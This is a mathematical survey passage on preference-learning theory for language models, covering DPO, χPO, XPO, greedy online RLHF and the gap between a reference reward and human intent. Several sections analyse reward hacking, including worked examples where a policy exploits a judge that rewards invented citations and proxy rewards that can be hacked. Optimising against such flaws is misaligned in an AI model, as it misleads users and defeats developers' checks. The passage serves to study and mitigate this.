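Without pessimism, both error terms remain, so the bound contains C^π for the comparator and C^π̂ for the trained policy. Because the trained policy isn't known in advance, a guarantee has to allow for the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. Theorists call this all-policy coverage. With pessimism, only the comparator's coefficient remains, so the guarantee needs only single-policy coverage. If π0 sometimes gives good responses, the learner can compete with a policy that gives them more often, even if the class also contains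 policies that produce text π0 never produces.

DPO has no protection of this kind. Xiong and colleagues show that even with infinitely many labels, the DPO loss does not constrain how the fitted policy treats responses that the data-generating policy never gives. DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy π* only if the data include every response that π* can give.

### A stronger penalty than KL

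*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL penalty is too weak to reliably keep the policy near the data. The error on the trained policy's responses can grow like the square root of C^π̂, whereas the penalty is at most η log C^π̂. A square root eventually outgrows any multiple of a logarithm, so the error can exceed the penalty when C^π̂ is large.

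The example has four responses and n labelled pairs. The starting policy gives a safe response, with true reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a response with reward 0 the rest of the time. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner doesn't know which. With n = 1,000, there is about a 13% chance that neither appears in the data. The labels then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may guess wrong.

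Suppose it does, with η = 0.05. The KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, so its regret against the policy that always gives the safe response is 0.48. Raising η lowers the regret to a minimum of 0.03 at about η = 0.145, beyond which the policy stays too close to π0. With a chi-squared term added to the penalty and η = 0.05, the policy gives the worthless rare response about 0.5% of the time, and its regret is 0.003.

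The chi-squared divergence averages half the squared relative change in probability, ½(π/π0 − 1)², over π0's responses. Unlike KL, it is directly tied to coverage, because C^π equals 1 plus twice the divergence. Ignoring constants, the hard term plus the penalty is therefore √C^π̂·ε − η·C^π̂, which is at most ε²/(4η) for any C^π̂. The penalty removes the trained policy's coverage coefficient from the bound, as the explicit margin did, but no margin has to be computed.

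χPO, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, is a one-line change to DPO. DPO treats η·log(π/π0) as the reward, while χPO uses η·(π/π0 + log(π/π0)). The logarithm stays because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula can't be inverted. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy maximises the penalised objective under its own implied reward, so the cancellation still works without a separate reward model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η = 0.05, the KL-optimal policy can make a response up to 485 million times more likely than it was under π0. With the mixed penalty, the factor is at most about 21.

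Their main theorem measures regret without the penalty, so let V(π) = E_π[r*]. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparator π at once and up to constants,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≲ M·e^(2R)·√(C^π·log(N/δ)/n) + η·C^π + M²·e^(4R)·log(N/δ)/(η·n)

Here R is the range of r*, N is the number of policies in the class, and M bounds the reward gaps that those policies imply. The second term comes from being too cautious, and the third from trusting the estimated reward too much. For a given comparator, the right η reduces both to the size of the first term.

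The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model and also appears in earlier results. Because it multiplies a square root, the number of labels needed grows with e^(4R). This is about 55 at R = 1 and about 163,000 at R = 3, the reward gap at which 95% of labellers agree. The best η also depends on coverage coefficients and policy values that nobody knows. A default η that doesn't depend on them gives a bound with C^π in place of √C^π.

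Huang and colleagues call χPO "provably robust to overoptimization", and in February 2025 they described it as the first practical, general-purpose offline method with that property. They limit the claim to the statistical side of the problem, and the theorem assumes that training finds the true maximum of the χPO objective. Under that assumption, it guarantees a policy nearly as good as any comparator with a modest coverage coefficient, but it offers little for a comparator with a coefficient of 72 billion.

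### What the assumptions require of the labeller

| Assumption | Where it is needed | What it requires of the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry choices | Both theorems | Choices must follow one score per response, but the score can be a bad one |
| Bounded rewards | Both theorems | The lower-scoring response must win sometimes, so a judge with fixed verdicts fails |
| Realizability | Both theorems, as linear rewards in one and as a sufficiently rich policy class in the other | Scores must depend only on things the learner's model can represent |
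| Independent labels | Both theorems | Standards must not drift, and one label must not influence the next |
| Labelled responses come from π0 | χPO | Nothing, since developers choose the pairs |
| Bounded implied rewards | χPO | Nothing, since this restricts the policies |
| Coverage of the comparator | Needed for either bound to be small | Nothing beyond labelling the pairs supplied |

No row requires the labeller to be right, but the Bradley–Terry assumption matters more than it seems to. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough once preferences can be arbitrary, as in the game-based approach of the previous section. They construct two problems in which π0 covers an equilibrium policy well, yet any algorithm, with any number of labels, has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them. In a game, a policy's worth depends on how it does against every rival,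 including rivals whose responses the data never contain. Under Bradley–Terry, each response has a single score, so the learner doesn't need those comparisons.

### When the model classes cannot represent the truth

Shi and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF that uses a separate reward model, without assuming realizability. To isolate the effect of the model classes, they first assume infinitely many labels and perfect optimisation, and measure the penalised objective under r*.

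If the reward class contains r* but the policy class can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF still finds the best policy available, while DPO can end up with a worse one. If the policy class is rich enough but the reward class is too small, DPO finds the optimal policy and RLHF can fall short. Nika and colleagues found a constant error for RLHF in the linear setting that comes from a reward class that is too small, and they show that adjusting η can control DPO's error. When both classes are inadequate, Shi and colleagues show that the two methods perform equally well if the classes are equivalent, and that otherwise either can do better.

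The first failure is probably the more common one at equal model size. A reward model only needs to score a finished response, but a policy generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the policy has to reflect the rewards of all possible continuations, weighted by how likely π0 is to produce them. The function it has to represent can therefore be much more complicated than r*.

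The same complexity can increase the number of labels needed even when both classes are rich enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of the d features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model fitted to favour sparse solutions has an estimation error of order √(k·log d/n), up to logarithmic factors. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because its target also depends on π0 and so is no longer sparse.

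However, d/n shrinks faster than a square root, so the advantage only exists when labels are scarce. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, the square-root formula gives an error of 0.03 at 100,000 labels and d/n gives 0.1. The two are equal at about a million labels. For regret, the RLHF bound contains a fourth root. If the factors that depend on the data are also set to 1, the crossing point falls to roughly 48,000 labels. Beyond that point, the theorem doesn't show that RLHF is better.

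### Overoptimisation is the gap between r̂ and r*

Overoptimisation usually means that a model gets worse with further training while its measured reward keeps rising. In these theorems, "worse" means worse under r*, and the cause is that r̂ differs from r* on responses the labels don't cover well. More labels close this gap if they cover the right responses and the model classes can represent r*. If the classes can't represent r*, part of the gap remains however many labels are added. Neither more labels nor larger models reduce the separate gap between r* and the intent reward h.

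With pessimism, the trained policy can give a wrong answer more often as labels accumulate. In the earlier example, 60% of hurried raters choose the persuasive wrong answer. Suppose that π0 gives this answer 5% of the time, that η is 0.5, and that the margin measures uncertainty relative to the right answer. If 60 of 100 labels favour the wrong answer, Hoeffding's margin is wide enough to lower its score below that of the right answer, and the trained policy gives it 3.8% of the time. If 6,000 of 10,000 labels favour it, the margin is narrow and the share rises to 9.6%. With unlimited labels the share reaches 10.6%, and the policy is then optimal for the raters' reward, as the theorem guarantees.

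At 100 labels, uncertainty about what the raters would choose protected the policy, but that uncertainty doesn't depend on whether the raters were right. Similarly, suppose a judge adds 0.01 to a response's score for every word. Pairs of responses usually differ in length, so the labels soon determine the bonus precisely, and pessimism subtracts almost nothing from it.

The chi-squared penalty gives some protection against any error in the reward, including the difference between r* and h, because it limits how far the policy can move from π0. But the η that Huang and colleagues recommend falls in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many labels cuts the penalty to a tenth. This makes sense if the labels come from the right reward function, but if they don't, it leaves the policy freer to follow the wrong one.

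## Guarantees when new labels can be requested during training

Pessimism steers a policy away from responses that the labels don't cover. A developer who trains online, and so can still ask for labels, can instead generate those responses and have someone judge them.

### The online protocol

Training runs in rounds, and round t has four steps.

1. Draw a prompt and generate two responses from the current policy π_t.
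2. Ask the labeller which one is better.
3. Add the comparison to all the earlier ones.
4. Refit on the whole collection to get π_{t+1}, still penalising distance from π0 and not from π_t.

Online DPO refits the policy after every comparison. Iterative DPO, which is closer to what developers do, collects a large batch of comparisons from each policy and updates only a few times.

The new labels are for responses that the policy gives, including those it gives only because r̂ is too high for them. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good responses, the next labels go mostly to the eleven or so that scored highly by luck. Those responses now win about half their comparisons, so their scores fall.

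### Good responses that never come up

Sampling from the current policy can correct an overrated response but not an underrated one that the policy never gives. Xie and colleagues prove this with a two-response problem. Response a has reward 1, response b has reward ½, and π0 gives a with probability ε = exp(−1/(8η)), where η is the weight of the penalty for moving away from π0.

Nearly every round then compares b with itself. A label on two identical responses fits every policy equally well, so if the learner breaks the tie by staying at π0, the next round will probably compare b with itself too. This continues for 1/(2ε) rounds with probability about 37%, and the regret is at least 1/8 throughout. The same argument applies to iterative DPO and offline DPO.

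| Penalty η | Rounds for which learning can fail |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.01 | about 134,000 |
| 0.005 | about 36 billion |

The number grows exponentially in 1/η, so the result only matters when the penalty is small. A small penalty also lets a policy produce answers very unlike those of π0, which is the case that interests Xie and colleagues.

### XPO's exploration bonus

XPO makes two changes to online DPO. It draws only one of the two responses from the current policy and the other from π0. It also adds a term to the DPO loss:

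α·[log π(b₁) + log π(b₂) + … + log π(b_t)]

Here b_i is the response that π0 supplied in round i, and α > 0 sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimises the loss, so the extra term lowers the probability of responses that π0 has already supplied and raises the probability of all other responses.

To see why this amounts to exploration, rearrange the closed-form solution from the background section:

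r*(x, a) − η·log(π*(a | x)/π0(a | x)) = η·log Z(x)

The right-hand side is the best achievable value of J for the prompt. If a policy gives a familiar response less often and the response's reward stays the same, the left-hand side goes up, so the policy implies a higher value for the prompt. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the bonus therefore selects one that implies a high value. Theorists call this optimism, the reverse of pessimism. The learner collects a high reward if the optimistic guess is right, and otherwise finds the mistake from the labels.

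In the two-response problem, the first comparison is almost certainly b against b, in which case the DPO loss is the same for all the policies. Because of the bonus, the algorithm then chooses the policy that rarely gives b. In the next round that policy gives a and π0 gives b, so the label is informative. Response a wins 62% of such comparisons, so a few hundred labels are enough to show that it is better.

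After T rounds, XPO returns its policy with the highest J. Because J depends on r*, Xie and colleagues suggest estimating J from validation data, which would need more labels.

### The theorem and its factors

Xie and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constants,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C_cov·log(NT/δ)·log²T / T)

- T is the number of rounds, with one label per round.
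- R is the range of r*, and N is the number of policies in the class.
- V bounds the rewards that the policies imply, so that |η·log(π/π0)| is at most V for every policy and response.
- C_cov is the coverability coefficient.

The policy class must contain π* (realizability), and the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Reaching a regret of ε then takes a number of rounds proportional to C_cov·log N/ε², ignoring other logarithmic factors.

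Coverability measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover every policy in the class:

C_cov = min over μ of the maximum over π and a of π(a | x)/μ(a | x)

The coverage coefficient in the offline theorems compares a policy with π0. C_cov instead compares policies with whichever distribution μ makes it smallest, and the learner doesn't need to know μ. In the two-response problem, a μ that gives each response half the time shows that C_cov is at most 2, while the best policy's coverage coefficient under π0 is about 268,000 when η = 0.01. The theorem's main achievement is to replace that coverage coefficient with C_cov in the guarantee.

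The size of C_cov for a real language model is unclear. If the class contains a million policies, each of which gives its own distinct response nearly every time, C_cov is about a million. A class that could do this for every possible paragraph would have an astronomically large C_cov. Xie and colleagues point out that C_cov can be much smaller when the policies resemble each other, but they don't estimate it for any language model.

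The factor e^(2R) also appears in the bound for χPO, and Xie and colleagues call it intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Later work has tried to avoid it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) measures regret in win probabilities instead of rewards, and its bound on that regret has no exponential factor. Where the logistic curve is flat, labels give little information about the size of a reward gap, but a mistake about the gap also has little effect on the win rate. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) obtains a bound of order T^((η+1)/(η+2)) that is polynomial in everything else, and conjectures that removing the exponential necessarily makes the rate in T slower. At η = 1 the exponent is 2/3, compared with 1/2 when there is no penalty.

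The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of XPO's loss. The bonus makes that loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as η shrinks. The assumption is therefore least safe for small penalties, where the statistical guarantee is most valuable.

### How the proof works

Write g(a) = η·log(π(a)/π0(a)) for the reward that a policy π implies. For a single prompt, the closed form for π* gives an exact identity:

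J(π*) − J(π) = E_π0[η·log π − η·log π*] + E[(g(a) − g(b)) − (r*(a) − r*(b))]

In the last average, a comes from π and b comes from π0.

The part containing the logarithms measures how far the policy's implied value falls short of the true best value, and is negative for an optimistic policy. Since π* is fixed, XPO's bonus estimates this part using responses sampled from π0, and minimising the loss pushes it down.

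This leaves the policy's error about the reward gap between its own response and one from π0. XPO sends exactly these pairs to the labeller. The DPO loss keeps the squared error on past pairs to order (log N)/t after t rounds. But the current policy differs from the past ones, so the proof has to show that accuracy on old pairs carries over to new ones.

Coverability limits the total probability that the learner's policies can put on unfamiliar responses, however many rounds there are. A response a counts as new until the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to C_cov·μ(a). No policy can give it more than C_cov·μ(a) in one round, so its total while it is new is at most 2·C_cov·μ(a). Summing over all responses gives at most 2·C_cov. Once a response is no longer new, the past data contain it often enough to control the error, up to a factor of log T. Choosing α to balance the terms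 gives an average regret of about √(C_cov·log N/T), and the best of the T policies is at least as good as the average.

### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

An average regret of order 1/√T means a cumulative regret of order √T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a slower growth for a simpler method. In each round the learner fits r̂ by maximum likelihood, takes the policy that is optimal for r̂, and compares one of its responses with one from π0. There is no bonus and no margin. In the notation used here, the cumulative regret is at most of order

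e^(1/η)·d·log(NT/δ)

where N is now the number of candidate reward functions. The number d is the eluder dimension, which measures roughly how often a new comparison can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. The same form of bound holds for general preference models without scores, with regret measured against the Nash equilibrium. The earlier result for that case implied growth of order √T.

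Two properties of the KL penalty explain the result. First, it keeps every candidate policy close to π0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any such reward makes a response at most e^(1/η) times more or less likely than π0 does. Every response that π0 can give therefore keeps some chance of being sampled, so the algorithm explores without a separate exploration strategy.

The other is that regret depends on the square of the error in r̂, because J is flat near its maximum. In the South African president example, where the true reward gap is 1, an estimate of 0.62 gives a regret of 0.027. An estimate of 0.81 halves the error and cuts the regret to 0.006. If the error in round t is about 1/√t, then over a million rounds the errors add up to about 2,000, but their squares add up to about 14.

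*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves the quadratic relation for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL. Its bound for greedy sampling grows as (log T)² and has no exponential factor, but it assumes that the available responses cover all the feature directions.

Without such an assumption, e^(1/η) can be enormous. It is 7.4 at η = 0.5, about 22,000 at η = 0.1, and about 3 × 10⁴³ at η = 0.01. The greedy result is therefore consistent with the two-response problem, in which passive sampling fails for exponentially many rounds, because regret that grows like log T may still start from a very high level. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had already obtained logarithmic growth with optimism in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, with a factor of 1/η instead of e^(1/η), but their learner observes rewards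 directly rather than comparisons.

In the simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimism. The simulations used six responses and η = 1, which makes the exponential factor only 2.7, so they don't test the case where the two methods should differ most.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for on-policy DPO with batches. Each round's policy gives good responses more often, which improves the coverage of the next batch, and with suitable settings the error can fall faster than exponentially in the number of rounds. But each batch must be large enough to allow learning under π0's coverage, and in the worst case that size is exponential in the reward range.

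### When regret stops growing

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the cumulative regret of greedy online RLHF can stay below a fixed number however long training runs. The result uses a different regret, which Kang calls temperature-zero regret, that leaves out the randomised policy and counts only the reward lost by choosing the response that r̂ ranks highest.

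In the president example, any positive estimate, including 0.62, has a temperature-zero regret of zero because it ranks the right name first. With 100 labels, the chance that at least half favor the wrong name is below one in 100,000.

The theorem needs several conditions.

- The class of candidate rewards contains the labeller's reward, and it is compact, which holds for example if the class is finite.
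- Under every reward in the class, the best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin.
- In each round, the learner finds the exact maximum likelihood estimate.

Under these conditions, a candidate reward either ranks the right response first or loses at least some minimum amount of reward. Any candidate that loses reward fits the labels worse than the true reward by at least a fixed amount. The chance that such a candidate still fits best after t labels is at most a constant times e^(−ct), for some c > 0. The sum of these chances over t is finite, so the expected total regret is finite. The KL penalty contributes in the same way as before, by keeping the policy giving all of π0's responses so that the labels keep testing every candidate.

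The margin condition is hard to satisfy for language models because most answers have a near-copy that differs by a comma and is about equally good. Kang replies that the condition should apply only to responses that differ enough for users to notice. That is a sensible way to model the problem, but a reward model doesn't group responses this way by itself.

The constant can also be very large. For pairwise comparisons with rewards between −1 and 1, c shrinks in proportion to e^(−8/η). If η = 0.5 and every wrong candidate's average log-loss on π0's responses is at least 0.1 higher than the true reward's, the formula gives a bound on total regret above 800 billion. In Kang's simulation, with six responses and 50 repeated runs, total regret levelled off after roughly 100 rounds, so the formula can be far too pessimistic. The simulation used a problem chosen to have a clear margin, and Kang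 notes that the fitted class as a whole violated the margin condition.

| Result | What the regret counts | Growth of the total over T rounds | What can make the bound useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Penalised objective J | √T, up to logarithms | Large C_cov or reward range |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | J, or the equilibrium value | log T | Small η |
| Zhao and colleagues | J, with rewards observed directly | log T | A very complex reward class |
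| Kang | Top-ranked response only | Bounded | Small margin or small η |

### Policy training with the true reward available

The policy stage of RLHF is online in a different sense. Developers can have the reward model score any response at almost no cost, so the policy gets new feedback at every training step. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyse only this stage in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume ground-truth rewards are available for every prompt and response, and ask whether a policy trained on n prompts also does well on new ones.

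The reward is linear in a set of features, and the policy class has the matching exponential form. If the training prompts cover nearly all of the feature directions that new prompts need, with a shortfall of order 1/n, then the regret bound is of order 1/√n up to logarithms and does not depend explicitly on the number of features. If the prompts are varied enough, the maximiser on the training set is exactly the true reward's parameter, because π* is the best policy for each prompt separately and so is also the best for any sample of prompts.

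Practical training adds an error that shrinks with the number of steps S, at order S^(−1/4) for gradient ascent and S^(−1/8) for the stochastic version. Matching the 1/√n rate, where n is the number of prompts, therefore takes about n² steps with gradient ascent and n⁴ with the stochastic version. For 1,000 prompts, that is about a million and a trillion steps, respectively.

This analysis uses no human labels. If developers train against a reward model, its scores serve as the "ground-truth" rewards, and the theorem bounds regret under those scores. Li and colleagues write that the bounds may miss risks from complex human preferences, and that using them in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified model could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. They also warn that a stable algorithm will pass on any societal biases in the training data.

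### What the learner checks its guesses against

New labels are a natural remedy for reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score highly without being good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preference feedback this way and describes a typical online baseline. The baseline trains an ensemble of reward models on all the preferences so far, draws up to 200 new samples from the current policy, and has the labeller compare the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most.

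Requesting new labels where the ensemble disagrees corrects errors in r̂, except those that all ensemble members share, since these trigger no queries. The online theorems formalize this correction. Online learning also has an advantage over pessimism, because the policy can learn to give excellent responses that π0 rarely gave.

New labels check the policy against the labeller's reward, which can differ from the intent reward h. Suppose the labeller is a judge that scores answers with invented citations 1 point above honest ones, while h scores them 3 points below. Let π0 invent citations once in a million answers, and let η be 0.05. The best policy under the judge then invents citations 99.8% of the time. That policy's regret is zero under the judge and about 3.7 under h.

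A few thousand offline comparisons would probably include no invented citations. With passive online sampling, the first would appear after about 500,000 rounds on average. XPO would find the flaw much sooner because its bonus favours responses that are rare under π0 and might score highly. Its guarantee depends on C_cov and not on how often π0 gives a response, and this applies to the judge's mistakes as much as to good answers that π0 seldom produces. Under the argument for optimism, an optimistic guess leads to either a high reward or a useful correction. With a flawed judge, the guess can also be right about the judge but wrong about people, and no later label corrects it.

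Faster convergence therefore means that the policy reaches the judge's optimum sooner, and that optimum reflects the judge's errors. Labels from a judge also cost less than labels from people, so a developer can pay for far more rounds.

Some experimental evidence suggests that retraining the reward model may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing and found that patterns favoured by the preference model spread to most responses. Retraining the reward model on the behaviours discovered did not prevent the hacking, and its test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. Explicit penalties, updated during training as new patterns appeared, worked better, although they can only act on a pattern after the policy has started to show it. The experiment doesn't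 establish why retraining failed. The labels may have favoured the patterns, or the new data may have changed the reward model too little.

If people answer the queries instead, the same theorems apply to people's labels. In the citation example, this solves the problem if the labellers check sources. With a gap of 3, 95% of labels go against the invented citation, so a handful of comparisons would stop it. This is the strongest argument for online training, since it requires only that people recognise a bad answer when they see one.

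If the labellers don't check, they are like the hurried raters discussed earlier, and more rounds don't help. The theorems also pool the labels from all rounds and assume that one fixed r* generated them, which is harder to accept in online training than for a single batch. The responses change as the policy improves, and raters who see only polished answers may start to judge by a different standard than they did early on.

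## From regret under the reference model to regret under human intent

The theorems so far bound regret under r*, the reward behind the labels. When r* is a reference model's score, they support a fidelity claim, which is that the policy does well under that model. An intent claim is that the policy does well under the intent reward h, which represents what people want. Getting from a fidelity claim to an intent claim requires bounding some extra terms, together called the transfer gap, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

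### The transfer inequality

Keep J for the penalised objective under r*, and write J_h for the same objective with h in place of r*:

J_h(π) = E_π[h] − η·KL(π‖π0)

The penalty is the same in both objectives, so J_h(π) = J(π) + E_π[h − r*] for every policy. Let π_h be the human-best policy, the one that maximises J_h, and let π̂ be the trained policy. Substituting for both gives

J_h(π_h) − J_h(π̂) = J(π_h) − J(π̂) + E_{π_h}[h − r*] + E_π̂[r* − h]

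No policy scores higher than π* under J, so J(π_h) is at most J(π*), and therefore

regret under h ≤ regret under r* + E_{π_h}[h − r*] + E_π̂[r* − h]

The term with π_h is large if the reference underrates the responses people would most prefer, and the term with π̂ is large if it overrates the responses the trained policy gives. This is the same split as in the offline section, with h as the truth and r* as the estimate. Pessimism can't help here because the labels contain no information about r* − h.

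The KL terms cancel, and so does anything that depends only on the prompt. If a judge scores every answer to a hard question two points too low, one extra term rises by two and the other falls by two, so their sum doesn't change. In the South African president example, r* puts the right name 1 point ahead and h puts it 3 points ahead, so the two rewards differ by 2 on that response. The extra terms are 1.993 and −1.662, which add up to 0.33, and the regret under h was 0.247.

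A difference in scale between r* and h changes the best policy. If r* = 2h, the two rewards rank everything the same way, but the best policy for r* at a given η is the best policy for h at η/2. That policy moves further from π0 than people would choose.

### The price of a uniform error

Suppose that r* and h differ by at most ε on every response. Each extra term is then at most ε, and

regret under h ≤ regret under r* + 2ε

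More labels from the reference model reduce the regret under r* but not the 2ε term, which cannot be made smaller without further assumptions. Suppose people score response a 0.19 above response b, and the reference model scores a 0.1 too low and b 0.1 too high. The reference model then scores b 0.01 above a. If the penalty is negligible, the best policy for r* always gives b and loses 0.19 under the human scores, just under the allowance of 0.2. Extra labels would only add evidence that b scores higher under r*.

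A larger penalty reduces this effect. If π̂ is the exact optimum for r*, its regret under h is η·KL(π*‖π_h), by the identity in the background section. The two policies differ by a factor exp((r* − h)/η) and a normalising constant, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the regret by ε²/(2η). With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.5, this bound is 0.01, while the 2ε bound is 0.2. The new bound is smaller whenever η is above ε/4. It doesn't depend on the number of labels either.

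Few people would claim that a judge is within 0.1 of human intent on every possible response. Evidence about judges is usually an average over some set of responses, which supports only a much weaker claim.

### Three responses

Take one prompt with three possible responses (the numbers are invented):

| Response | π0 | h | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a careful answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B, a vague answer | 0.499 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
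| C, an answer with an invented source | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The reference is exactly right about A and B and badly wrong about C. The two rewards rank a pair of responses drawn from π0 differently only when exactly one of them is C, which happens in 0.2% of draws. The rewards therefore agree on the ranking of about 99.8% of pairs, or 99.6% excluding pairs of identical responses. A developer who checked the reference against people on 500 pairs drawn from π0 would have a 37% chance of seeing none that reveals the problem.

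Now train to the exact optimum for r*, so that the regret under r* is zero.

| η | Share of response C | Mean r* | Mean h | Regret under h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 9.8% | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The starting policy's mean h is 0.60. At η = 0.1, training clearly succeeds by human standards, and almost all of the improvement under r* is real. At η = 0.02, training produces a policy that people would find far worse than the starting policy. Only η differs between those rows, while the reference, the agreement rate and the regret under r* are the same.

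Training favours C over A by a factor of exp(0.2/η), and π0 favours A over C by a factor of 500. The switch happens where these factors are equal, at about η = 0.032. Mean h is already under 0.60 when η is below about 0.038.

### Carrying accuracy from the starting policy to the trained one

What does an average error under π0 imply for a policy that has moved away from π0? Rewrite the trained policy's term as an average over π0's responses, weighting each response by how much more often π̂ gives it:

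E_π̂[r* − h] = E_π0[(π̂/π0)·(r* − h)] ≤ √(C^π̂)·√(E_π0[(r* − h)²])

The offline section used the same step, called a change of measure, to bound the error of the learned reward r̂. Here the second factor is the root-mean-square disagreement between the reference and people, and more labels do not reduce it.

In the three-response example, the disagreement is 0.9 on a response with probability 0.001, so its root mean square under π0 is √(0.001 × 0.81), or 0.028. At η = 0.1, the coverage coefficient is about 2.1 and the bound on the trained policy's term is 0.04. At η = 0.02, the coefficient rises to about 956 and the bound to 0.88.

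The actual regret under h at η = 0.02 is 0.80, only 0.08 below the bound. That gap is the amount by which π_h falls short of π* under r*, which the transfer inequality drops. The human-best policy's term adds nothing here because the reference never underrates a response.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. An error-regret mismatch, in their terms, occurs when a reward model has low error on the data distribution but still produces a policy with large regret. They attribute this mainly to the distribution shift during policy optimisation. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret.

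The change of measure gives a threshold for "sufficiently low." No policy in the example can have a coverage coefficient above 1/0.001 = 1,000, so keeping the trained policy's term below 0.1 for every possible policy requires a root-mean-square disagreement below 0.1/√1,000, about 0.003. The reference's disagreement is about nine times that.

The bound is far looser for language models. At the KL divergence of 25 that Xiong and colleagues cite, the coverage coefficient is at least 72 billion, and its square root is about 270,000. The bound stays below 0.1 only if the reference reward differs from people's by no more than 0.0000004 on average.

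### When the two rewards are correlated

A reference model's scores rarely come in the same units as h, so people often report a correlation. One can turn this correlation into a guarantee about the gain over π0, which is a more modest goal than low regret. This guarantee doesn't involve the human-best policy, so one no longer needs to know whether the reference underrates excellent answers.

Let z_r and z_h be the two rewards standardised under π0 (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation), and let ρ > 0 be their correlation under π0. The argument has four steps.

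1. Look at the part of the reference's score that h does not explain, u = z_r − ρ·z_h. Under π0 it has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ².
2. Because u averages zero under π0, its average under π is E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)·u].
3. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), where χ² = E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)²] = C^π − 1. (Huang and colleagues define the divergence as half of this.)
4. The average of u under π is also the gain in r* minus ρ times the gain in h, both in standard deviations.

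Rearranging gives

gain in h ≥ (gain in r* − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves this inequality for a proxy reward and a true reward. It calls a proxy hackable if the two rewards are correlated under the starting policy but the best policy for the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. By that definition, the reference in the three-response example is hackable, because its best policy without a penalty always gives response C.

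The correlation in that example is 0.990. At η = 0.1 the inequality guarantees a mean h of at least 0.767, and the true value is 0.783. At η = 0.05 the guarantee is 0.729 and the true value is 0.731. At η = 0.02 the guarantee drops to 0.113 and the true value is 0.116. So a very high correlation supports a useful claim about human intent as long as the policy stays fairly close to π0, and the formula can be used to find where that claim fails.

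It also shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the correlation falls. The gain in r* cannot exceed √χ², so the guarantee is positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of that maximum. This fraction is 14% at ρ = 0.99, 44% at ρ = 0.9 and 87% at ρ = 0.5.

Two strong correlations don't guarantee an equally strong third one either. If a learned reward correlates with a gold reward model at 0.9, and the gold model correlates with people at 0.9, the learned reward's correlation with people could be as low as 0.62.

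ρ is hard to estimate because it depends on rare responses. A sample of 500 human-scored responses from π0 would have a 61% chance of missing response C. If it did, the sample correlation would be exactly 1, and the formula would imply that the entire gain in r* was real.

### Can the guarantee always be made positive?

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side of the inequality positive. They argue from their experiments that this often doesn't matter in practice.

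In their construction, part of the proxy's variation lies between prompts, and no policy can change that part. For a language model that answers in one step, we can remove this variation before computing ρ by subtracting from each reward its average under π0 for that prompt. The subtraction leaves the gains unchanged in raw units.

If the correlation is still positive and the scores are bounded, a policy with a positive guarantee exists. One example is π = π0·(1 + t·z_r) for a small t > 0. The subtraction makes its probabilities sum to one for every prompt. Its gain in r* is t and its χ² is t², so its guaranteed gain in h is t·(1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ. That is 0.63t at ρ = 0.9 and 0.27t at ρ = 0.5. The improvement may be tiny, since t must be small enough to keep every probability positive.

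### Agents that take many steps

The derivation treats a response as a single choice. Laidlaw and colleagues also cover agents that act repeatedly. For these agents, the distance between policies has to be measured between their occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions they encounter over time. Penalising differences in action probabilities at each step isn't enough. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a broad family of such penalties, including KL and chi-squared, there are problems in which a policy raises the penalised proxy objective but lowers the true reward. In their construction, the agent is slightly more likely to leave a good state at each step, and so spends much more of its time in a bad one.

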